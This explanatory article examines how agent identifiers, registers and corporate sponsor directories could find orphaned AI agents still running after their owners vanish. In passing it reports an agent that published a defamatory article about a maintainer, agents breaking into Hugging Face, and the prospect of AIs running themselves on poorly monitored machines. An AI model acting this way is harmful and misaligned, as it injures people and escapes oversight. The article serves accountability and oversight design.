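# Agent identifiers linked to accountable humans as a means of finding orphaned AI agents

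## What an orphaned agent is, and how an identifier leads back to a person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, calling online services or spending money, with little supervision. It normally acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal, that has to answer for what it does. An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after its principal has ceased to exist or can no longer be reached. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have proposed giving each agent an identifier that leads back to its principal, much as a license plate leads back to a car's owner. The proposals mainly address fraud, malfunctions and trust between strangers. Whether the identifiers would also reveal orphaned agents depends on how they work.

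The word "agent" can refer to a product with millions of users or to one running copy of it. An orphaned agent is a copy that has lost its principal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the copy an agent instance, meaning the model and its basic software as set up for one user, with that user's history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can serve different people and behave differently, so an investigator can learn little about either one from a record about the model.

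Many instances run on the computers of a deployer, which *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organization that runs AI systems for users, giving OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. A person who runs an agent at home or on rented servers has no separate deployer. If there is a deployer, it can still switch the agent off once the principal is gone. Otherwise that job falls to whoever owns the hardware, who may not know an agent is on it.

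### Where the worry comes from

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raised the problem in a July 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He discussed the argument at length that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Zittrain identifies three qualities of agents: they work out their own means to a general goal, they act on the world outside the chat window, and they need no further prompting once they have started. He calls the last of these "set-it-and-forget-it".

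Most online services require customers to keep paying, which provides a regular check and leaves a trail. But someone can buy ten years of computing for an agent in advance, as people do with domain names, and walk away. The agent keeps running even though, in Zittrain's words, "whoever got it started might be long gone". In one of his examples, a person puts $500 into an agent that harasses a named victim wherever the victim appears online, then forgets the grudge.

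Zittrain also complains that nobody keeps an inventory of where AI models are running, who set them up and for what purpose. He compares the agents to space junk. The US military tracks the larger pieces, but in his view nobody is responsible for dealing with them.

Two of his remedies apply to orphaned agents. One borrows from internet routing, where routers discard a packet of data after a maximum number of hops. An agent would likewise pause after a set number of steps until a human revived it. The other is a label on an agent's traffic, like a license plate, that others could use to reach the process or person behind it. A step limit would stop an orphaned agent even if nobody noticed that its principal had vanished, while a label helps only if someone checks it. Most later work on identifiers has developed the label. The number of agents has meanwhile grown, and Axios' *The bot population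 bomb* (2026) reported a rapid rise in the bot share of web traffic during 2025.

### How an agent loses its principal

The clearest case of an orphaned agent is one whose owner has died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. There will be a death certificate and perhaps an executor, but an executor can only deal with an agent they know about.

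Companies can also cease to exist. Leibo and colleagues point out that the law makes a company reachable through registration, designated agents and a headquarters. Dissolution removes these at roughly the same time, but it has a date and leaves a public entry. Some looser organizations never formally dissolve. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that belong to a decentralized autonomous organization (a group that runs its affairs through votes on a blockchain) whose members stop participating.

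An employee's departure is a less clear case. The employer still exists and remains answerable, so strictly speaking the agent has a principal. But if the only name on file is the former employee's, a complaint may go unanswered, and the remaining colleagues may not know what the agent was for. The agent can make this worse by setting up recurring jobs of its own. According to tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026), the user often does not remember asking for such a job and has no list of them to check.

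Finally, the principal may still be around but no longer connected to the agent. An email address lapses, or an owner loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent. On a blockchain, the key may be the only proof of ownership, and Hu and Fangting note that the network provides no way to distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one. Someone usually has a record of a death, dissolution or departure, but a lapsed email address goes unnoticed until someone writes to it.

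Orphaned agents have no settled name. Leibo and colleagues call them "ownerless"; according to tianpan.co, the security community calls them "zombie agents"; and Hu and Fangting prefer "feral".

### Agents that only look orphaned

The loose vocabulary is misleading, because some agents that people call ownerless have an owner who is hiding. In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the Python library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him. In his account, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes an agent "of unknown ownership". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous.

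The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, rotated between model providers so that no single company saw everything it did, and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without instruction. But the operator remained its principal throughout, receiving its messages and keeping it running for six days after the article appeared. How independently an agent acts is a separate question from whether it has a principal, though the two are easily confused. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer who works with Zittrain, gives what appears to be the same agent as an example of one without an owner.

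Other agents are merely unattended. Chan and colleagues (2024) describe a case they credit to Zittrain. A user runs an agent that gathers recommendations from many websites, and it malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums without the user knowing. The websites use its identifier to alert the deployer, who investigates and may shut the agent down. The deployer also tells the user, who was careless but could still be reached.

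For an unattended agent, then, a notice may be enough. A hidden operator has to be identified, which a link to a legal identity would do. For an orphaned agent, a notice reaches nobody and the link identifies someone who is gone, so a third party has to decide what happens to the agent.

### From the agent to the person

In an invented example, a joinery workshop subscribes to a purchasing agent that monitors its stock of timber, screws and varnish and reorders on thirty days' credit. The workshop is the principal, and the software company that hosts the agent is the deployer. A timber merchant that takes the orders is a counterparty, meaning any person, service or other agent that deals with an agent. The workshop has paid for three years of hosting in advance. In the second year, its owners dissolve the workshop's business, and nobody remembers to cancel the agent.

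When the workshop signed up, the deployer gave the agent an identifier, a unique string that refers to this one instance and links to information about it. The deployer also authenticated the workshop as a legal person, by checking its company number, and then linked the workshop to the agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) call these two steps identity binding. The link need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers disclose customer details in criminal investigations.

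The result went into a register, a store of records that links identifiers to principals and that others can query. The agent carries a credential, a signed token that it presents to prove its identity or authority. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) defines three roles for one widely used kind of credential: an issuer makes and signs claims, a holder presents them, and a verifier checks them. The model had become a web standard by May 2025, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). In the example, the deployer is the issuer, the agent is the holder and the merchant is the verifier. Credentials can expire, and issuers can revoke them, but this deployer renews the agent's credential automatically while the subscription is in credit.

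To get from the agent to a person who will answer for it, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the agent.
2. The agent shows an identifier.
3. The identifier resolves to a record.
4. The record names a principal.
5. The principal answers.

The merchant notices nothing for several weeks after the dissolution, because the orders look the same as before. Then an invoice goes unpaid and a driver finds the workshop locked. The merchant finds an identifier attached to the last order. If the owners had run the agent themselves without an identifier, the merchant might not have been able to trace it any further. Access tokens and internet addresses are the usual substitutes, but they work poorly because a token identifies a user to only one service, and an address can change or have several users.

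The merchant next has to find the record that the string refers to. This is possible only if somebody still keeps the record and will show it to the merchant or to an authority acting for the merchant. The record may contain little, since some online services know their customers only by a pseudonym. This deployer did its checks, so the record contains a company name, a company number and an email address. The merchant's email bounces because the company that should pay the bill and cancel the agent no longer exists.

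So only the last of the five links fails. Tracing the identifier still helped, because the merchant now knows who the deployer is and can ask it to stop the agent. That works only if the deployer responds, and Chan and colleagues (2024) concede that deployers could be unresponsive too.

### Why a verifiable record can be wrong

The workshop's record would pass every technical test. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can rely on an agent's ID: the ID must arrive as its author created it, the claimed author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the agent that presents it, and the counterparty must trust the author. They call a system of IDs verifiable if it defends against attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent.

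None of this shows whether the contents are true. "Accuracy is not the same as verifiability", they write, since an author can make mistakes in an ID that nobody has tampered with, or let a correct entry go out of date. Their example is OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card, the document that describes the model and its testing. A record that was correct when made but no longer matches the facts is a stale record.

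Sporny and colleagues make the same distinction. In their standard, verification establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, and it includes a check on the credential's status if it has one. "Current" means that the issuer still stands by the statement. The workshop's credential is still current a year after the dissolution because nobody told the deployer, so the deployer has not revoked it. Better signatures would not help, because somebody has to learn that the company is gone and tell the issuer.

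### Following a complaint and searching a register

The merchant used the identifier in the way most proposals describe. After something went wrong, the injured party followed the chain from a known agent toward an unknown person. A proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers bases its privacy rules on this use. A neutral third party would hold sensitive data about principals and disclose it through legal process if an agent's actions caused harm.

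A complaint can reveal an orphaned agent when an investigator follows the chain from the agent's identifier to the last link and finds that the principal is gone. But this method finds orphans one at a time, and only among agents that have given somebody a reason to complain. If the workshop's agent had spent a prepaid balance on market reports about the price of oak, its suppliers would have had no reason to complain, and the agent could have run until its hosting expired.

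To find that agent, someone has to go through the register and check whether the principal in each record is still there. This works even if the agent has no victim and nobody has noticed it. But it depends much more on the register. The agent must be in it, and the record must contain something the searcher can check against an outside source, such as a company number to compare with a list of dissolved companies. The searcher also needs permission to read records about principals whom nobody has accused of anything.

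Searching for orphaned agents is harder than tracing one after a complaint, and an identifier scheme that handles complaints well can still fail at it. A complaint supplies evidence that something is wrong, but a search has to find that evidence, and the register alone may not contain it. The entry for a dissolved workshop can be identical to the entry for one that is still operating and has had no reason to update its details.

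## The case for registering every agent to a responsible person or company

Someone harmed by an AI agent may learn that an AI did the damage but not whose AI it was, and so not know whom to sue. An agent can act under any name, start other agents and disappear when it has finished. Supporters of registration therefore want every agent to be linked, before it acts, to a person or company within a court's jurisdiction.

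Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make the argument with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits the homeowner because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The log lists an agent that nobody claims, and several others stopped running long ago. A court has to know whose agent made the connection before it can consider whether anybody was careless. Arbel and his coauthors call this link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity". They doubt that users will supply it voluntarily, because anyone who makes or uses an agent runs some risk of liability and would, other things being equal, prefer its actions to be hard to trace.

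Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that customers may also prefer an agent if they can find someone to hold to account when it goes wrong. Similarly, passengers get into strangers' cars partly because a ride-hailing company has checked who the driver is.

All of these arguments depend on the principal still being around. They may be hiding, careless, or hard to tell apart from other users, but once they are identified, the law can be applied to them. An orphaned agent has no such principal. A register may still help, though for reasons most of its supporters did not have in mind.

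Most of these papers propose something weaker than registering every agent. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only "limited experimentation", mainly for agents that move money or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls for the ability to link an agent to a legal person, but not necessarily a requirement to do so. Arbel and his coauthors go furthest. They think the law should eventually require registration of any AI that acts in public.

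### From identifiers to a national register

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues asked a broader question than who is liable: how governments and the public could find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents were being used. One measure they proposed was an identifier on an agent's outputs. The simplest version would show only that an AI agent was involved. A unique identifier would point to a particular agent and could lead to an "agent card" describing the agent, its underlying system and the parties behind it. In their example, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

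By June 2024, Alan Chan and a partly different team had worked out the identifier in more detail. An ID in their scheme has two parts. The identifier is a string with one code for the system and another for the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone who deals with the agent, and the ID can contain them or link to them. For a basic version, the team suggests a system card, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it has created.

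That list omits the user's name. They would attach a user identifier only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI controls critical infrastructure, and perhaps show it only to government authorities. Otherwise, the deployer might keep its own database matching IDs to user accounts. An outsider could therefore trace an ordinary ID to the deployer, but only the deployer could identify the user.

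The scheme also distinguishes parties that receive an ID directly from the agent, such as a service it uses, from auditors or regulators who get it later from records. Chan and colleagues discuss how long an ID should remain available after the agent has stopped, and compare this with how long banks must keep their files. An orphaned agent presents the opposite problem, because it keeps running after the person named in the record is gone.

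Their security analysis has a similar limit. They propose encrypted connections, digital signatures and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output to protect against altered, forged and borrowed IDs, but none of these measures would detect a user's death.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* followed in January 2025. Its main addition was identity binding, the authenticated link from an agent to a legal person. Chan and colleagues point out that the record can name others besides the agent's user. A manager who reviews the agent's actions, the employer, or an insurer that has agreed to cover some of the harm may share responsibility. In their sketch of a company run by agents, each agent has "at least one human" who can answer for it. Recording several names makes a large difference for an orphaned agent, because the manager and the company remain on record after an employee resigns.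 Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a register for certain agent IDs.

In March 2026, Arbel and his coauthors proposed a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with real estate.

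A national register would record each A-corp's existence, its owners and its public keys. Each public key has a matching private key, which the AI managing the A-corp holds and uses to sign its actions. A counterparty can check a signature against the register and confirm within a fraction of a second that the A-corp authorized the action. The register could also show limits on each agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 or an expiry date.

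Arbel and colleagues compare the signature check with the way a bank checks a limited liability company today. The bank looks the company up in a state register, finds its registered agent and managing members, and contacts them to confirm that the person asking for a loan speaks for the company. This can take days. The signature check is much faster, but it skips contacting these people, the one step that would reveal a missing owner. If the managing members have died, the bank's calls go unanswered, whereas an A-corp's signature remains valid for as long as an AI holds the key.

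Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, partly because principals may be dead or hard to locate. They want the law to be able to act against the AI side directly. Unlike the other four proposals, theirs would let a victim recover money from an A-corp even if its owner had died, because the A-corp itself owns property.

But the same design would also make an orphaned agent last longer. An A-corp is meant to persist while everything inside it changes, and the law restrains it by seizing its assets after a wrong. A badly run A-corp would eventually run out of money and stop, but one that covered its costs and harmed nobody could continue for decades after its owner's death without giving anyone a reason to investigate.

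### The August 2026 design, step by step

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that by the summer of 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a version of the A-corp, and that a similar proposal had been introduced in Delaware in July. They were less sure that AIs need legal personality, and thought existing law might provide enough accountability without it. They proposed a system of agent IDs, which 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies designed at a two-day meeting that August. Gillian Hadfield, who teaches AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University and was also a senior author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, hosted the meeting with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work.

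The meeting took place shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators traced that attack to OpenAI, but the next one might be harder to trace. A criminal could hide their involvement, or AIs "without a human principal" might try to run themselves on poorly monitored machines. Such an AI is similar to an orphaned agent, although the three seem to mean a system that has escaped rather than one that somebody left running.

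In their design, the agent first signs up with a third-party registry, which links it to a legal person. In the earlier example of the joinery's purchasing agent, the registry would record the joinery's company as the principal.

The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. The PPID means little by itself, but a merchant who needs to know more can send a request to the registry. "Pseudonymous" means that the string does not reveal the principal. In existing identity systems, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different string for the same user, so two counterparties cannot use the strings to tell that they dealt with the same user. The meeting summary does not say explicitly whether this holds for agents. If it does, a timber merchant and a varnish supplier with complaints about the same agent could not tell that it was the same one, and only the registry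 could link the complaints.

The agent also registers a profile in advance. Hadfield and colleagues would make some of its contents standard:

- a "bill of materials", with the models the agent uses, their evaluations and the company that provides the agent;
- the principal, meaning the legal person for whom the agent ultimately acts;
- the agent's authorization, including its scope and who approved it.

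Further fields, such as a description of what the agent is trying to achieve, would depend on the industry.

The counterparty decides how much of this to look at. The timber merchant could ignore the agent's identity, confirm that a PPID exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. For a small order on familiar terms, most merchants would presumably stop at the PPID, which would still exist a year after the joinery was dissolved. A merchant who asked for more would get the name of a company that no longer exists and an approval from one of its former directors. The merchant could check the name against a public list of dissolved companies, but the design does not require this.

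The last element is escrow, in which a neutral third party can hold the link from a PPID to a principal and disclose it only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm. The unpaid timber invoice might meet that condition, but merely buying market reports would not. Protecting principals' privacy is reasonable, but the restriction also means that nobody can look up the link just to check whether the principal is still alive.

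Hadfield and colleagues want IDs that work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years", and that follow an agent when somebody copies it, splits it into versions or merges it with others. Over twenty years, many principals will die, move or go bankrupt, but the proposal has no similar requirement for changes in the principal. It also doesn't put anyone in charge of finding out about those changes, since it is meant to start with voluntary adoption by industry, without a new law or government body.

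### A malfunctioning agent whose user is gone

Registration looks much better in the scenario of the malfunctioning recommendation agent from *IDs for AI Systems*. Suppose the user died three months before the agent began spamming forums.

The forums can still report the agent's ID to the deployer. The deployer sees several complaints about one ID, investigates, and can shut the agent down, all without the user. The only step that fails is the last one, telling the user what happened, and by then the agent may be off.

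Each service could also block the agent without using an ID, but the agent could then move on to services that have not encountered it. A well-designed interface could also alert the user. Chan and colleagues think this could work for attentive users, and offer IDs as a backup for those who are careless or have many agents running in the background. An alert cannot work if the user is dead, which leaves only the IDs.

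The deployer will probably act alone if the fault is serious, but if the fault looks minor, it may prefer to warn the customer and leave the decision to them. The agent then keeps running, because a warning does not require a reply. The deployer could learn a good deal from the customer's silence if it were waiting for an answer, but nothing in the scenario makes it wait.

Switching off one agent may also leave others running. In another scenario from the same paper, an agent makes scam calls through sub-agents, which may have several deployers, and each sub-agent's ID is linked to the agent that created it. Investigators follow these links up to the user. If the user is gone, the links are more useful for finding the sub-agents, since the deployer can follow them down and ask other companies to stop those too. This works only if the links are complete, and a user can avoid creating one by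 copying an old agent's inputs into a new agent by hand.

### The deployer as a fallback

A victim needs the user's name to know whom to hold liable and the deployer's name to know who can stop the agent. For an orphaned agent, the deployer's name is more useful, because an insurer or an heir might pay for the damage but cannot switch off a program on somebody else's servers. The deployer can switch it off and can also see what it has been doing.

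The user and the deployer are also unlikely to disappear together. Users can die, change jobs or lose their passwords without affecting the company that hosts their agents. If the deployer goes out of business, its servers will usually shut down, stopping the agent. So a record naming both covers the case that matters most here, in which the agent is still running but its user is gone.

Some of the five proposals lack this fallback. The A-corp register names owners, but it doesn't necessarily show where an A-corp's agents run, because an A-corp can buy computing from any willing seller. The profile in the August 2026 design includes the company that provides the agent. That helps if the company also runs the agent, but a company that only sold the software may be unable to turn the agent off.

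The fallback is weakest for people who run agents themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the details of this case to future work, but suggests a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues security certificates to websites. Such a service could give a self-run agent an ID but could not stop the agent, because the service would not be running it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) suggests that companies renting out computing power could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they use identifiers or similar measures. One forgotten agent on a cheap rented server would not prompt such a request. But an agent card can also name the compute provider, so that people can complain to the provider, which can switch off the server. If the agent runs on a dead user's home computer, it will probably stop when somebody clears out the user's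 belongings.

Many self-run agents still depend on a company, because their software runs at home but sends each decision to a large model that the company hosts. *Visibility into AI Agents* counts such companies as deployers, and they can cut an agent off from its model. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, weakened this control by rotating between model providers, so a ban by one would have left the agent with the others.

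An agent can have a deployer and still lack a working fallback. Chan and colleagues concede in *IDs for AI Systems* that a deployer may not respond to complaints, and their scenario provides no next step if it doesn't. They also mention chains of deployers, in which one company runs a system for another, which modifies it and sells it to users, but they leave these for later work. An ID that names only the reseller is of little use if the reseller has closed while the company behind it still runs the agent. When a business runs its own agents on rented servers, it is both principal and deployer, so if it dissolves, the agent loses both.

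### No place in the record for a missing principal

A register designed with orphaned agents in mind might record when someone last confirmed the principal. It might mark a record "principal unreachable", so that a merchant could tell it apart from one in good order. It might also require someone to check, and to act if nobody answers. None of these features appears in *Visibility into AI Agents*, *IDs for AI Systems*, *How to Count AIs*, the August 2026 design, or the parts of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that deal with identity binding, certification and agent IDs, although each work contains something close.

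| Proposal | Parties a record can name | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents* | User, developers, deployer, compute provider | The agent card can state whether the agent has a set lifetime |
| Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* | Deployer, and the user where stakes are high | Regular audits could check whether attributes are accurate |
| Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | User, managers, employer, insurer | Issuers could revoke certificates; when they should do so is an open question |
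| Arbel and colleagues | Human owners of the A-corp | Owners record changes of ownership; permissions can have an end date |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Principal and agent provider | Existing protocols allow a principal to delegate authority that can be revoked |

The time limits are the most promising of these, because an agent with a one-year lifetime stops after a year even if nobody knows that its principal has gone. But the agent card only states whether a limit exists, and an A-corp's permissions may run for any period. In *How to Count AIs*, an AI manager also grants permissions to other agents, so it could presumably renew them without asking a human.

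Revocation is less help, because someone has to do it and the obvious candidate, the principal, is missing. The rule on changes of ownership has a related weakness. A buyer will make sure a sale is recorded, because the sale has no effect until then. When an owner dies, nobody has the same reason to file anything until an heir comes forward, and the heir may not know the A-corp exists.

Audits could in principle reveal that an agent's principal has died. But the inaccuracy Chan and colleagues had in mind was an out-of-date system card, which an auditor can detect by comparing documents. An auditor would have to contact the user to find out whether they are still there, and the paper does not say that anyone should.

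*Visibility into AI Agents* also proposes that deployers monitor agents as they work and flag those that gain unusual influence, for example through very large payments or a great many sub-agents. The deployer could pause the flagged activity until the user explicitly approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. If there were no user, the activity would stay paused. This provision is separate from registers, yet it would do the most to expose a missing principal. It would not catch an orphaned agent whose activity is ordinary, such as one that orders screws and varnish in normal quantities.

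## The case for naming a human sponsor in each organization's own directory

The operators of a national register have no obvious way to find out that a principal has gone, but employers handle departures routinely. When someone leaves, the personnel department records the date, payroll stops, and the IT department closes the person's accounts. If the staff directory also listed every AI agent in the company with an employee as its sponsor, the company could use the same departure record to find the agents that employee had left behind.

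Microsoft (2026) defines orphaned agents as those whose owners have left the organization or no longer have active accounts. The employer is still the principal of such an agent, but it can do little about an agent it has forgotten.

Microsoft announced its first controls for these agents in August 2025. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) describes upcoming tools for administrators to find, block and delete agents made by people who had left. By June 2026, the company had released a broader product, Entra Agent ID, to all its customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an outside assessment of several such systems, ranks it among the most mature available to businesses. Other companies sell similar products, and WSO2's also records each agent's owner and purpose.

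### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft Entra is a service in which organizations keep the accounts of their staff and software. Agent ID adds an account for the agent itself, called an agent identity, which developers create from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft divides responsibility for each identity among three roles:

| Role | Required? | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, usually a developer or IT specialist | No | Change settings and credentials; appoint owners and sponsors; disable, re-enable, delete or restore the identity | |
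| Sponsor, usually someone on the business side | Yes, at creation | Request access for the agent; change its sponsors; disable the identity or delete it reversibly | Change technical settings; re-enable or restore the identity |
| Manager, the agent's superior in the staff hierarchy | No | Request access for the agent's user account | Modify or delete the agent |

The sponsor matters most for orphaned agents because sponsors decide whether the company still needs an agent. During a security incident, they may also have to say whether the agent's behavior is normal. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and some kinds of staff group can be sponsors.

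Microsoft lets sponsors disable an agent, but they need an owner or administrator to re-enable it. Its documentation contradicted itself about re-enabling until September 2026. EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation, recorded the correction. This arrangement suits a new sponsor who doesn't know what an agent does. They can disable it, see whether anyone reports a problem, and ask a colleague to restore it if it turns out to be important.

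### What happens when a sponsor leaves

Suppose a credit controller at the timber merchant from the earlier example sets up an agent to chase unpaid invoices, becomes its sponsor, and later resigns. The personnel department enters her last day in its system, which copies the date into her Entra record.

If the merchant has set up Microsoft's workflow for departing sponsors, it starts on that date by default. The workflow emails the credit controller's manager and any co-sponsors about the change, then makes the manager the agent's sponsor. A separate workflow can disable her account on the same day. The agent keeps running because it signs in with its own identity.

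This arrangement is new. In April 2026, Microsoft listed only the two email tasks, both in preview, meaning customers could try them before full release. By May, it had added the transfer to the manager and dropped the preview labels. The full template needs a license for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, and the transfer works only if the departing employee has a manager on record.

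Elsewhere, Microsoft says that sponsorship passes to the manager automatically when a sponsor leaves, so the transfer task looks partly redundant, but the emails are still needed. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* explains that without a workflow, the manager does not know that the sponsorship has passed to them. The directory then names a valid sponsor who has never heard of the agent, which the guidance calls "orphaned accountability".

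### Listing the agents that former employees left behind

The workflow is little help with people who left before the merchant set it up. To find their agents, an administrator can search the company's inventory in Microsoft Defender, its security product, using a ready-made query for agents with disabled owners. A reposted copy of the query shows how it works:

1. It lists every staff account that is currently enabled.
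2. It takes the latest record of each agent and drops the agents that someone has deleted.
3. It returns the remaining agents whose owner is not on the list of enabled accounts.

The query searches the whole inventory without waiting for a complaint, which the earlier proposals for registers do not provide for.

The details of such a query affect what it finds. In June 2026, Microsoft documented a new table of agents that replaced the one this query used, so administrators need an updated version. The version for Agent 365 also leaves out agents that are already blocked. KQL Search's *Orphaned Security Agent Detection*, a user-shared query for the new table, looks for owners who have no entry in the directory. It would miss an agent whose owner's account is disabled but not yet deleted, because that owner would still have an entry. It also skips agents with a blank owner field, which may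 need attention most.

All of these queries check owners, but Agent ID requires only a sponsor. To check sponsors, an administrator can use Microsoft's list of agent identities, which has a column for owners and sponsors, but would still have to compare the names with the accounts of people who have left.

Once the administrator has a list, Microsoft suggests quarantining the agents while someone assesses them, then finding each one a new owner or deleting it. Pentyala (2026) demonstrates a rule that reassigns ownerless agents in bulk to the previous owner's manager. The rule covers only agents made with Agent Builder, a simple tool for customizing Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft supports reassigning shared agents by hand only if they were made with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

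Disabling an agent's identity prevents it from getting new tokens, which it needs to sign in to services that rely on Entra. But the program may keep running, and it may have other credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore recommends that companies offboard agents much as they do employees, by deleting the identity from the central directory, removing it from every list of permissions, and transferring or shutting down whatever the agent owned. If a company only revokes an agent's access, the agent's registration and its trusted connections to other systems may remain.

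### Why a departure is better evidence than silence

An unanswered email is weak evidence that a principal has gone, because they may be on holiday or the message may have gone to spam. An entry in a personnel record is much stronger evidence, and no one has to write to the principal and wait for a reply to get it.

The employer also has reasons unrelated to agents to keep the record accurate. If the merchant fails to record the credit controller's departure, it goes on paying her. Even if an employee dies or stops coming to work, the personnel system will soon reflect it, because someone has to decide what to do about their salary. An outside deployer may receive no comparable notice about the user of an agent registered with it. The joinery's deployer, for instance, did not hear that the joinery had been dissolved.

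Entra can also use a sponsor's silence, by letting the agent's access expire. An organization can give an agent its permissions in an access package, a bundle that expires on a set date. Before that date, the sponsor gets a notification and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor is missing or does nothing, the agent loses that access, even if the personnel department has made a mistake. Organizations can also have sponsors reconfirm periodically, though this setting is still in preview.

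Microsoft has also introduced an inactivity policy, which is less useful for finding orphaned agents. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that the preview version notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. This removes unused agents, but it would miss an orphaned agent that keeps placing orders or sending reminders.

### When nobody can say whose agent it was

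All of this depends on the agent having its own identity, with a person's name attached to it. Otherwise, investigators may find an agent at fault but be unable to trace it to an accountable principal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this principal attribution failure in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and identify three causes within a single organization.

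One cause is shared credentials. The agent acts through a service account (an account meant for software) that several people share or nobody owns. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed organizations for the identity company Aembit and published the results in March 2026. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents used shared or generic service accounts for agents. If five agents use one account, that account's record won't show that one agent's creator has left.

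Another cause is an agent that works for many people without recording whose task it is doing. Naming a sponsor only partly solves this, because the sponsor answers for the agent's existence and general purpose. An investigator who wants to know who asked for a particular payment also needs a log of requests.

The remaining cause is a gap in the identity system, which may not link agents to accountable people at all. Microsoft's development platform, Foundry, can leave a partial gap. Unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when a developer publishes it. Until then, the directory can show who sponsors the shared identity but not who is responsible for each agent using it.

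Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations give each agent a persistent ID linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behavior. They also recommend that organizations manage agents in their existing identity and access systems, with specific permissions, rather than let them run on shared accounts or their principals' own credentials. They say the technology for both already exists in mature standards.

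In the Aembit survey, 31% of respondents said agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity. This is poor practice because it makes the agent's actions look like the person's, but when that person leaves and the IT department disables their account, the agent should lose its access too. An agent with its own identity keeps its access after the person responsible for it leaves. Following the advice of Reid and colleagues therefore makes an organization's agents easier to trace but also more likely to outlast the people responsible for them, so the organization needs a way to name successors.

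Disabling an agent may leave its sub-agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, and that agents have time limits in case the signal does not arrive.

### How many organizations can name an agent's owner

The closest published figure comes from another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which Strata Identity commissioned. According to Strata, only 28% of organizations could reliably trace an agent's actions to "a human sponsor" in all their environments. The Alliance itself wrote more loosely "to a human or system" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Tracing an action to a system does not identify the employee responsible, so if the survey question used the looser wording, the share that could name a person is probably lower than 28%.

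In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% of organizations reported keeping a real-time registry of their agents, and 32% had records that were not updated in real time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. An organization in any of the last three groups could run a perfect query for departed owners and still miss agents, because its list would be out of date or nonexistent.

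In the Aembit survey, respondents said whom their organizations hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. These answers identify departments, so they reveal little about whether anyone could name the person responsible for a given agent.

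Strata and Aembit both sell identity products and benefit if the problem looks large. The surveys also rely on self-assessment, which may lower the numbers, since a company cannot report agents it does not know about. The figures are good enough to show that many organizations lack the records the sponsor model depends on, but not to estimate how many orphaned agents they have.

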